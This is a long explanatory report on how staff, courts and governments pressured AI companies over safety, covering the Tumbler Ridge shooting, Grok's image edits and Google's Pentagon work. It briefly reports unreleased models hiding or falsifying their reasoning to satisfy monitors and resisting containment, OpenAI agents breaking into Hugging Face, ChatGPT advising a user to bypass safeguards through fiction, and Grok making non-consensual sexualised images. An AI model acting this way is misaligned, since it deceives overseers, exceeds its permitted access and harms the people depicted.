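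Experts interviewed for PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the two companies' warnings also served to win public favour and let them set their own safety terms. That is a fair reason to distrust the details of executives' proposals. It does less to explain why hundreds of researchers signed, some of whom described how frightened they were.

### The November 2026 report on unreleased models

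Four months later, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI took a similar worry to a journalist. Mills's sources said the companies' unreleased models were far more powerful than anything on sale, and that staff had found them difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of these models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and some feared the executives would choose profit over safety.

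Some sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company "doesn't make it safe", since its own staff would still be using it. It said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases.

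Because Mills protected her sources, readers cannot tell how many worked on the models in question or how representative they were. But more than two dozen sources is a lot for this kind of story, and Amodei confirmed part of her account. In an essay on November 30, he wrote that Anthropic had recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Anthropic had already mentioned a training delay in its reply to Mills, so her article cannot have caused it. Internal staff may have won the delay before any outsider knew of the dispute.

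The article had a clearer effect on politicians. Mills (2026) collected their reactions the next day in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*. Senator Mark Kelly wanted independent examiners inside the companies, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a halt to advanced AI development. Senator Brian Schatz said leaving the matter until the following year was indefensible.

Within a week the executives were asking for regulation again. VandeHei and Allen reported that Amodei suggested a 60- to 90-day wait before a company could use a new model to develop the next one, and wanted the government to be able to block training or releases. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, which companies could exceed only after proving their safeguards. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's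 plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect big companies because smaller ones cannot afford to follow them.

### Do cheap demands succeed more often?

| Demand | Cost to the company | Outside ally | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop threatening leavers' earned equity (OpenAI, 2024) | Low, since OpenAI said it had never carried out the threat | Vox | OpenAI withdrew the terms within six days |
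| Let staff warn the public when other routes fail (OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2024) | Hard to predict, with less control over confidential information | Well-known AI academics | OpenAI pointed to its existing hotline |
| Withdraw Copilot Designer until it is safer (Microsoft, 2024) | High for that product | CNBC | The tool stayed online, with some prompts blocked |
| Build tools that could slow AI development (several companies, 2026) | Low at first, and competitors would share any later cost | Two nonprofits | OpenAI and Anthropic agreed; no law by early December |
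| Stop training or releasing the most powerful models (some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026) | Very high | Axios and several senators | Executives asked for regulation; no law by early December |

Narrow demands that are easy to meet tend to succeed. Jones's case is the most useful for testing this, because he made a large demand and described small, specific faults in the same product at the same time. Microsoft refused the large demand and fixed some of the small faults within days. The petition also fits the pattern, because the companies had to give up almost nothing to endorse it, whereas the government would have had to risk falling behind China and damaging a stock market that depends heavily on AI.

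Five cases still prove very little. If the burden on the company made no difference, and companies agreed to two of the first four demands for other reasons, those would be the two least burdensome demands one time in six. The burdens in the table were also judged afterwards, when a demand may seem minor because the company agreed to it. These cases also became famous, and nobody has a list of the small requests that companies quietly refused or the burdensome ones they quietly granted.

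Expensive demands sometimes succeed, too. Google gave up Dragonfly, and a possible return to the Chinese search market, after its employees objected. The staff's bargaining power may matter as much as the cost. OpenAI's employees could all see how the exit terms affected them, and many could easily have found work elsewhere, whereas Jones was one manager in a very large company. Some leading AI researchers now have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and considerable freedom to criticise their employers, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026). Most other employees lack that protection, and OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 may have made them more cautious.

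An employee planning a campaign could reasonably start with a demand the company can meet in a week. But the company might then treat the matter as closed, as Microsoft could have done once the phrases in CNBC's story stopped working.

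## When courts and governments act after an internal warning was overruled

In June 2025, OpenAI's staff argued over whether to report a ChatGPT user to the police. The public learned of the argument eight months later, after she had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. It was too late to change that decision, but ministers, bereaved families and the provincial government could still press OpenAI to change how it makes such decisions.

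### The decision in June 2025

Over several days that month, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT, and an automated system flagged the chats. About a dozen employees debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's summary of that report, *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI banned the account but did not call the police, because it decided that the chats did not show a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", as its rule at the time required.

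Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who come back, but it found this account only after her name became public. On February 10, 2026, when she was 18, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. She injured 27 other people, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026).

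OpenAI was legally free to report Van Rootselaar or not. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), a law-journal article, notes that Canadian and US law allow a company to give personal information to the authorities in an emergency but do not require it. The ban enforced OpenAI's rules for using ChatGPT but did nothing to protect anyone Van Rootselaar might hurt. Nobody can know what the police would have done with a report eight months before the attack.

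### Ministers without a law to enforce

After the Journal's story, Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, summoned OpenAI's safety team to explain when the company contacts the police, as Osman (2026) reported in *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. He and other ministers met the company on February 24, and Solomon said afterwards that they were disappointed it had presented "no substantial new safety measures", according to Bloomberg Law's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). The justice minister, Sean Fraser, saw "systemic issues" in how OpenAI judged whether a threat was credible and imminent, The Logic reported. He warned that the government would make changes itself if OpenAI did not make them very quickly.

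OpenAI answered within two days. In a letter to Solomon, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, listed several new commitments and said OpenAI had heard the ministers' message "loud and clear". She also wrote that the company would have referred the June account to the police under its current rules.

According to O'Leary, OpenAI had been revising its rules for several months. If the looser rules were already in force before February 10, a review of old cases might have identified Van Rootselaar's first account in time. The letter did not promise to recheck old cases, but on March 5 Solomon asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether to refer each one to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), as Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*.

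Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats, so the ministers could only threaten to pass one. Their threat was believable because the government was already drafting bills on privacy and online harms. Solomon still thought OpenAI's commitments did not go far enough. As of late April, the government had not yet introduced a reporting law, according to The Next Web.

### The lawsuits

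The mother of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived with a severe brain injury, sued OpenAI in British Columbia in March. Seven families sued in California in April, accusing the company of failing to warn the police and aiding the attack. That month, Sam Altman published a letter to the town saying he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", according to *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

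On September 2 another 30 people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed suits in San Francisco. Eby said they sued because OpenAI walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). British Columbia filed its own suit on September 21. It wants OpenAI to pay towards the costs of the attack, including replacing the school, and a court to order changes in how the company handles chats that could lead to violence, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The province's attorney general said OpenAI had taken no meaningful steps to address the community's concerns. OpenAI said it remained committed to working with governments and the police.

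OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia. In its September motions, it said that the witnesses and records were there and that local courts were best placed to judge questions about Canadian policing, mental-health care and gun control, as Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California, and that some families might recover little more than funeral costs under British Columbia's wrongful-death rules.

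In November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026). The company argued that it had no duty to warn the police, and that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with a chatbot as it covers books and video games.

Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, had cited as precedent California's rule that psychotherapists must protect people their patients threaten. He argued that ChatGPT had acted like a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI's lawyers answered that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

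The comparison is weak in one respect, because a therapist knows a limited number of patients and OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users. But a duty covering only cases that staff have reviewed would be enough for Stacey's claim, since OpenAI's staff had already read these chats and discussed calling the police. The drawback is that a company could avoid this duty by reviewing fewer chats, much as fear of exposure in court can discourage a company from studying harms.

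### Who made the decision

The September complaints added the allegation that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team had concluded that Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP, but that the global affairs team overruled it. The global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, handles public relations and policy. Bond (2026) reported both the allegation and OpenAI's denial in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*.

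| Question | OpenAI's account | What others say |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI consider calling the police? | Yes | The Journal's sources agree, and say about a dozen staff took part |
| Did staff recommend a call? | O'Leary's letter says only that human review found no "credible and imminent planning" | The Journal's sources say some staff wanted to call; the plaintiffs say two reviewers recommended it |
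| Who decided against it? | Lehane was not involved, and the investigators do not report to him | The plaintiffs say Lehane or someone under him decided, and Altman approved |
| Why? | The chats did not meet the threshold | The plaintiffs say executives put the company's image first |

One complaint makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove from direct knowledge. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the claim "absolutely false" and said political and public-relations factors played no part. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him. In his statement to Bond, he did not name the person who made the decision.

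If the Journal's sources are right, this was an overruled warning whichever executive overruled it. The dispute over Lehane matters because it bears on whether a manager read the chats and judged the threat too vague, a decision others can criticise on its merits, or was worried about headlines instead. OpenAI's internal messages from June 2025 would probably show which, and the plaintiffs may be able to get them if the cases go ahead.

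Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, thought the problem went beyond this decision. He told Bond that "the only people looking at safety systems" were those who made money from them.

### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary's letter and OpenAI's April 28 post, *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), describe the current rules for contacting the police. OpenAI has kept the wording of the threshold almost the same but changed what counts as meeting it.

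| | Rule in June 2025 | Rule by early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
| Evidence | Signs of credible and imminent planning | The user need not mention a target, a means or a time |
| Who decides | Staff review chats that software has flagged | Staff do the same, with advice from mental-health and behavioural experts on hard cases |
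| Van Rootselaar's first account | Ban only | Ban and police referral, according to OpenAI |

The April post also describes the review process. Software flags a chat, and a trained reviewer reads it with the surrounding conversation. The reviewer can dismiss it, ban the user or refer it for a more detailed investigation, where staff use structured criteria to assess the risk. The post does not specify who settles a disagreement between investigators and managers, which was the problem in June 2025.

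OpenAI made its other changes over the following months:

| When | Pressure at the time | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Months before February 26, 2026 | Mostly none in public about this case | Consulted outside experts and began loosening its referral criteria |
| February 26 | Ministers had threatened to act | Promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on the thresholds its software uses |
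| April | Eby had revealed that Altman had agreed to apologise | Altman apologised, and the company published its review process |
| July | Families had sued in California, and so had the state of Florida | Began alerting parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence |
| October 30 | Survivors and British Columbia had also sued | Announced new limits on what ChatGPT says about attacks and weapons, and a safety report every six months |

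The October limits apply mostly to what ChatGPT tells people. It will give all users less detail about past mass attacks and will not reconstruct them. It will give teenagers less practical information about weapons, even when nothing suggests a violent aim. It will also be able to end a chat with someone who keeps returning to violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several chats end this way, as Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT teen safety*.

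These limits address specific complaints. Gebala's mother alleged in March that ChatGPT had described earlier attacks to Van Rootselaar. In September the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had told her she could get round its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. The new limits on past attacks apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", so presenting questions about those attacks as fiction should no longer work. The match suggests that the publicity and the lawsuits influenced OpenAI, although the company may also have been responding to Florida's investigation of it over another shooting.

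OpenAI made all these changes voluntarily, and no court or regulator could yet stop it from reversing them.

### Two hundred referrals in three months

In the October 30 post, OpenAI also wrote that "we made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026", a little more than two a day, and said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. It did not give the figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new rules increased the number. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company also did not say how many referrals led to an arrest or turned out to be mistaken.

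OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation between January and June 2026, or about 700 a day, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. US law requires companies to report child abuse material they find on their services, but they report threats of violence voluntarily. Companies can match many abuse images against a list of known examples, but they can't do this with threats, so a person has to judge what the user meant.

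OpenAI supported its claim about disrupted plots with two news stories, one of them about a farmer in Brazil. Police accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, investigators could not tell from the messages whether he or ChatGPT first raised the subject.

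The first of the six-monthly reports is due in early 2027. OpenAI has promised "relevant data" but has not committed to publishing the number of referrals by country or the number of mistakes. On the day OpenAI announced the reports, British Columbia's privacy commissioner said the company had gone to court to challenge an order to hand over documents about the shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

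### The case against reporting more users

Soon after the shooting, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposed lowering the threshold for reporting users to police. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), he argued that making companies liable for what users type would push them to watch private conversations more closely. The same reasoning would apply to email, text messages and stored documents, which technology companies also handle. If the threshold were too low, he wrote, innocent people could face a police investigation "or worse".

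The worry about false alarms is reasonable, because any search for something very rare produces mostly false alarms unless it is extraordinarily accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 million people use a chatbot and 300 of them are planning an attack. A filter that catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of everyone else would flag 270 planners and about 30,000 other people, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be right. Human reviewers can remove many of the false alarms, but they will disagree about the hard cases, as OpenAI's did.

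More reporting could also discourage people from asking for help. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may tell a chatbot before telling a doctor, and OpenAI says it wants ChatGPT to calm such users and direct them to support. But a user who expects a visit from the police may say nothing. No figures from OpenAI show how often this happens. The company's alerts to parents, and an option it announced in April for adults to name a trusted contact, may put off fewer people, but they help only if the person alerted can act.

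These objections are stronger against a general duty to search for dangerous users than against a phone call in June 2025. OpenAI had already found the chats and several people had read them, so a call would have needed no extra surveillance. Geist accepted that, in hindsight, reporting would have been better than only banning the account. He thought OpenAI should be judged on its process and whether it had followed that process. He also wanted the law to make companies publish their standards and how many reports they make to the authorities each year, because a minister had needed a meeting with executives to learn what OpenAI's rules were. OpenAI's April post and its October figure disclose some of this information.

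### Grok and the regulators

The harm done by Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was public from the start, so critics could prove it without a leak or an internal document. From late December 2025, users of X, the social network that xAI then owned, asked Grok to edit photos of real women so that they appeared in bikinis or less. Grok posted the results publicly, including some images that showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

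On January 9, 2026, X limited image-making by Grok's account to paying customers. Critics said this only turned the abuse into a paid service. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok. On January 12, the British communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. California's attorney general opened a separate investigation on January 14. The same day, X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing photos to show real people in revealing clothing, including for paying customers. It also said it would block such images in countries where they were illegal. Musk said he knew of no naked images of children made by Grok, and that it made images only when users asked for them.

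The restriction worked mostly on the part of the service that everyone could see. Reuters reported in early February that Grok's public account no longer produced sexualised images in the same volume. But when its reporters gave the chatbot photos of themselves and colleagues and asked for sexualised versions, it complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in one round and 29 of 43 (67%) in another about two weeks later. The reporters had often told it that the person in the photo did not consent. The drop between rounds is small enough to be chance.

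Less is public about xAI's internal safety staff than about OpenAI's. CNN reported in January that three xAI safety staff had recently left and that, according to one source, Musk was unhappy about limits on Grok. The Washington Post later reported that the safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. The departures and the team's size don't show whether anyone had recommended blocking these edits and been overruled. Even with management's full support, a team that small would have had trouble testing every new image feature before release.

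X acted two days after Ofcom opened its investigation. Several governments were pressing X at once, so Ofcom was not solely responsible, but a possible fine of a tenth of its revenue gave X a reason to hurry. Canadian ministers also got an answer from OpenAI in two days, with only the threat of a future law. After that, Solomon could only say that he was disappointed, whereas Ofcom could demand documents, set requirements and fine X if the restriction proved inadequate.

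### What a court can force into the open

The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits have begun to take some decisions about disclosure away from OpenAI. The company wanted the court to keep Van Rootselaar's chats with ChatGPT secret. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused and ordered the chats to be released on December 8 (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

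OpenAI had relied on British Columbia's privacy law, the continuing police investigation and a US law that protects electronic communications. Corley found that the police had not asked for secrecy, that the province opposed it, and that OpenAI had not shown that the US law applied to ChatGPT. She called a complete ban on release "particularly inappropriate" because journalists had already published parts of the chats. She let the parties withhold advice about making explosives and other weapons.

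The chats will let outsiders compare what the reviewers read in June 2025 with OpenAI's threshold, but the plaintiffs need OpenAI's internal messages to learn what the reviewers recommended and how managers replied. They may never get those messages if the judge accepts that the company had no duty to warn anyone or sends the cases to Canada.

A court order would also be harder to abandon than a promise. If British Columbia wins the changes it wants, OpenAI could not quietly drop them in a later reorganisation, as it could the six-monthly report. The families could win damages large enough to make other companies reconsider their own thresholds. But lawsuits like these begin only after people have been harmed. Seventeen months after the decision not to call the police, the two sides were still arguing about which country should hear the case and whether there was a case at all.

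A law that required companies to report credible threats could apply before anyone was hurt. The company's own reviewers and managers, who had disagreed about what "credible" and "imminent" meant, would still make the first judgement. If a regulator could inspect a sample of the rejected cases, someone outside the company would at least review some of the warnings that managers had overruled.

California's pending case against OpenAI may test how much an early internal warning counts in court. The state sued on November 16, 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. An OpenAI team saw a warning sign in late May, and what it told its managers could help show whether the company should have foreseen the attack. METR did not investigate what the team told them, but a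 court can order OpenAI to hand over the messages.

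## Checking whether practice changed and whether the change lasted

Most changes companies make under pressure are voluntary, as OpenAI's were after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and may not last. Critics and employees can use five checks to find out whether a company kept its word.

### Five checks

A tester can start by rerunning the original test with the same inputs and the same way of counting errors, as the Gender Shades auditors did in 2018. A cosmetic change may fix the published examples but not new ones like them, so the tester should try both. Some harms come from a decision rather than a product, such as what to sell to an army. Nobody can rerun a decision, but the company will probably face a similar one later, and critics can compare the two.

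The next step is to find the written rule, because a product may pass the test only because one careful engineer worked on it, and that engineer may leave. A useful rule specifies what the company will not do and who can allow exceptions. A rule that only requires the company to consider the harm permits almost any decision. Companies can edit a web page without saying what they removed, so a dated copy is worth saving.

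The third check is to find out who applies the rule, whom they report to, what staff and budget they have, and whether they can stop a launch. Internal staff can usually answer these questions, but outsiders have to piece the answers together from job advertisements, staff profiles and former employees. A new job title with no staff would be a cosmetic change, and so would a review committee that never refuses anything. Even a team that does real work may not last. Twitter laid off most of its bias researchers about a year after their contest.

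The next step is to look at the company's other products and its competitors. The company may have fixed the product in the news but left the same fault in another, or passed the disputed work to a contractor. If a rival takes over work that the company gave up, the people at risk are no safer, even though the company has changed.

The last check is to repeat the first four after a year. By then the company will have set a new budget and may have reorganised, and journalists will probably have stopped covering the issue. A temporary pause may have ended, or a rule may have gained so many exceptions that it no longer stops anything. A year is only a rule of thumb. Google's pledge not to build AI weapons stayed on its website for more than six years before the company withdrew it.

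### Google leaves Project Maven

In September 2017 Google won a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to help analysts interpret video from the US military's 1,100 drones. The aim was to target air strikes on Islamic State more accurately. According to The Intercept (2018), Google tried to conceal its role by working through another contractor.

The contract became public in March 2018. Almost 4,000 of the 85,000 employees of Alphabet, Google's parent company, signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel it, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018). Nearly a dozen employees resigned. More than 700 academics supported them by signing *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, an open letter published by ICRAC, a group that campaigns for limits on military robots. The academics wanted Google to end the contract, promise not to develop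 military technology, and keep people's personal data out of military use.

On June 1 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that "there will be no follow-on to Maven". Google would only finish the 18-month contract, which ran until March 2019. Executives had described Maven as a $9 million project, but The Intercept reported that the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year, so the protesters had won an expensive concession.

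They did not get the broader promise. Later that month Google published seven AI principles and a list of things it would not build. The list included weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. But it also said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Google called the principles "concrete standards" that would affect its business decisions, and said it was willing to adapt its approach as it learned.

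By March 2019 Google would have passed most of the checks, since the contract was ending and anyone could read the rule. One warning sign was an email to staff from Kent Walker, a senior vice president. Walker repeated the promise not to renew the contract, but according to The Intercept (2019), he appeared to hedge on whether Google would cut all its ties with the drone project. The competitor check was less encouraging. According to TNW's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*, Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, took over the work, so the Pentagon kept using AI on drone video after Google left.

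### The end of the weapons pledge

Google's military work grew in steps, and the first large one came while the pledge was still in force.

| Date | What Google did | How it compares with the 2018 pledge |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud-computing contract | Google had said it would keep working with the military |
| February 2025 | Removed its promise not to build AI for weapons or abusive surveillance | Ended the pledge |
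| December 2025 | Supplied its Gemini chatbot for GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI service | No pledge in force |
| February 2026 | Left a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms | Consistent with the old pledge |
| March 2026 | Supplied AI agents to the Pentagon's three million staff, on unclassified systems | No pledge in force |
| April 2026 | Allowed the Pentagon to use Gemini on classified networks | Staff feared uses that the pledge had ruled out |

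Google explained the 2025 change in *Responsible AI*, a post about its policies. It said that AI had become a general-purpose technology, as common as mobile phones, and that governments and international bodies had since published their own standards. It also described a global competition for leadership in AI, which it believed democracies should win, and said that companies and governments that shared democratic values should therefore work together on AI that "supports national security".

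The new principles still commit Google to human rights and international law, but they replace the list of refusals with a judgement in each case about whether the benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks. Google will also consider whether a customer wants something custom-built or a widely available product. Critics could have said that a weapons contract broke the 2018 rule, but under the 2025 version they would have to show that Google had weighed the benefits and risks wrongly, usually without seeing how it did so. The post does not mention weapons, so readers would have noticed the change only by comparing the new principles with the old. In its next annual report, Google (2026) said that the updated principles continued to guide its work.

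The drone-swarm contest shows that Google's internal reviewers could still stop a project after the pledge was no longer in place. Google had already advanced in the contest when it told the government on February 11 that it was withdrawing. It cited a lack of resources, but TNW reported that records seen by Bloomberg showed the decision followed an internal ethics review. The public learned of the decision more than two months later. Because Google gave a different reason, critics could not hold it to the review's reasoning on the next project.

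### The classified contract

Google employees began campaigning against a classified deal before the company signed one. In February 2026, according to The Decoder, more than 900 of them called on Google to support two limits that Anthropic was demanding from the Pentagon: no mass surveillance of Americans and no fully autonomous weapons. Employees also petitioned Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Dean wrote publicly that mass surveillance violated the US Constitution.

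On April 27, more than 560 employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, sent Pichai a letter urging him to reject classified work because Google could not prevent harmful uses it could not see. Google signed the contract at 4 p.m. that day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

Google's contract with the Pentagon allows "any lawful government purpose". It also says that the Pentagon should not use Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without "appropriate" human oversight. But it gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Google must also help adjust its safety filters if the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI,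 thought OpenAI's contract gave at least some guarantee against certain kinds of surveillance, while Google's gave none. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, so other clauses might weaken that guarantee.

The clause on surveillance and weapons looks cosmetic by the second and third checks. It names the harms that staff worried about, but does not define "appropriate" oversight or let anyone at Google stop a use that breaches the clause. It may still influence officials who want to keep a good relationship with a supplier.

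### The arguments for military work

Walker defended the contract in a memo the next day, the Financial Times reported in *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract*. He wrote that Google had "proudly" worked with defence departments since its earliest days, and that staying engaged would help democracies benefit from responsible technology. Google had done classified work before, for example on cybersecurity and diplomatic translation. He also pointed out that governments could already download open-source AI and use it for national security. Google told reporters that giving the Pentagon access to its commercial models was a responsible way to support national security.

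Walker's point about open-source AI suggests that a refusal would not have kept AI out of the military. But it does less to justify supplying Gemini, because the Pentagon would have had little reason to sign a contract if free models had met its needs.

Other supporters of military AI begin with the danger of falling behind. In 2018 the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, compared the race to adopt AI with the development of nuclear weapons in the 1940s. In its dispute with Anthropic, the government argued instead that a start-up had no right to dictate national policy. There is a good democratic case for letting elected officials decide how the military uses its tools, because voters can remove a government but not a technology executive. But a company may still choose what to sell, and voters also struggle to judge officials who use AI in secret.

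Refusing had also become riskier. After Anthropic held to its limits, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told the military and its contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Google's rivals had meanwhile accepted similar terms, so Google could no longer deprive the Pentagon of AI by leaving. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that a government announcement on May 1 named eight companies with agreements for classified networks.

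### Why the staff lost the second time

By early May 2026 the letter to Pichai had about 1,000 signatures, a quarter of the number in 2018, when the company was smaller. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, asked former Google employees why staff influence had shrunk. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven and shares the reporter's surname, said that layoffs had weakened employees across the industry. Google had also learned from 2018 and closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise.

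A DeepMind researcher told the reporter that many colleagues did not know about the contract because Google had never clearly announced it. The researcher thought models like Gemini were too large and slow to run inside a drone, but feared the contract would set the terms for more capable models. Cihon, Schuett and Baum had predicted in 2021 that staff would lose influence if AI specialists became easier to replace. Nolan's interviews fit that prediction, although stronger pressure from the government could also explain the loss of influence.

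Opponents inside Google then reduced their demands to more transparency and better oversight of the products the military would use, according to the Financial Times. Others left, including a director who resigned in June, saying that Google's management had lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher, had used his own time to draft limits and oversight rules for government AI contracts, with advice from experts in military and surveillance law. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he says that he took his case to Dean and then to the chief executive, and that Google never evaluated the draft. The draft applied to a contract that his managers wanted to sign.

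Two more DeepMind staff left in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, who had joined in 2023 to work on electricity grids, objected to Google's contracts with both the Israeli military and the Pentagon. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher, told the BBC that Google seemed to have little knowledge of how the Pentagon used its AI. Liguori said that staff were afraid of retaliation and that her contract in principle barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life. In its reply, reported in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the BBC's interviews, Google offered no change to the Pentagon contract but said that it reviewed all its public-sector contracts against its AI principles, gave staff safe ways to raise concerns and prohibited retaliation.

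Google's 2018 pledge had substance, because the company gave up a contract it expected to grow and kept the pledge for years. But Google's executives had written the pledge and could delete it. Nothing outside the company required them to keep it once staff had less influence and the government wanted more from the company.

### OpenAI's safety teams

At OpenAI the third check is the difficult one, because the people responsible for safety have changed so often.

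| Team | Its work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | How to control AI that is more capable than people | OpenAI announced it in 2023 and promised it 20% of the company's computing power, then dissolved it in May 2024 after both leaders left |
| AGI Readiness | How prepared OpenAI and the world were for AI that could match people at most work | Ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned |
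| Mission Alignment | Keeping the company to its stated mission | OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026, after 16 months, and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist"; he has since left |
| Preparedness | Assessing whether models pose catastrophic risks | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it in late July 2026; OpenAI denies this |

Two of these teams ended when their leaders left, so they may have depended more on those people than on any lasting commitment from the company. Budgets need checking too, as OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team shows. After the team ended, an outsider couldn't have told whether OpenAI was still keeping any of that promise without knowing who else there was doing the team's work and how much computing power they had.

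OpenAI argues that safety staff have more influence when they work within research. When the company moved safety into research in July 2026, Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told staff in a memo that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches (TNW, *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*). Ethics specialists at other companies similarly told interviewers that they achieved more when they joined a project early. A separate safety team may also assess models it does not know well, and engineers may file its warnings away without acting on them.

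Critics reply that safety staff who report to a research executive will find it harder to delay that executive's projects. Both sides could be right, because working closely with engineers helps while they are designing a model, but independence matters most when the company decides whether to release it. A company could put most of its specialists in research teams and still give a small separate group the power to stop a launch.

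### Reading the correction

In the dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team, much depends on the word used to describe the change. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) first repeated the Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team and divided its work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. The article said that no single team now had the whole picture. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) reported that OpenAI described the change as "streamlining".

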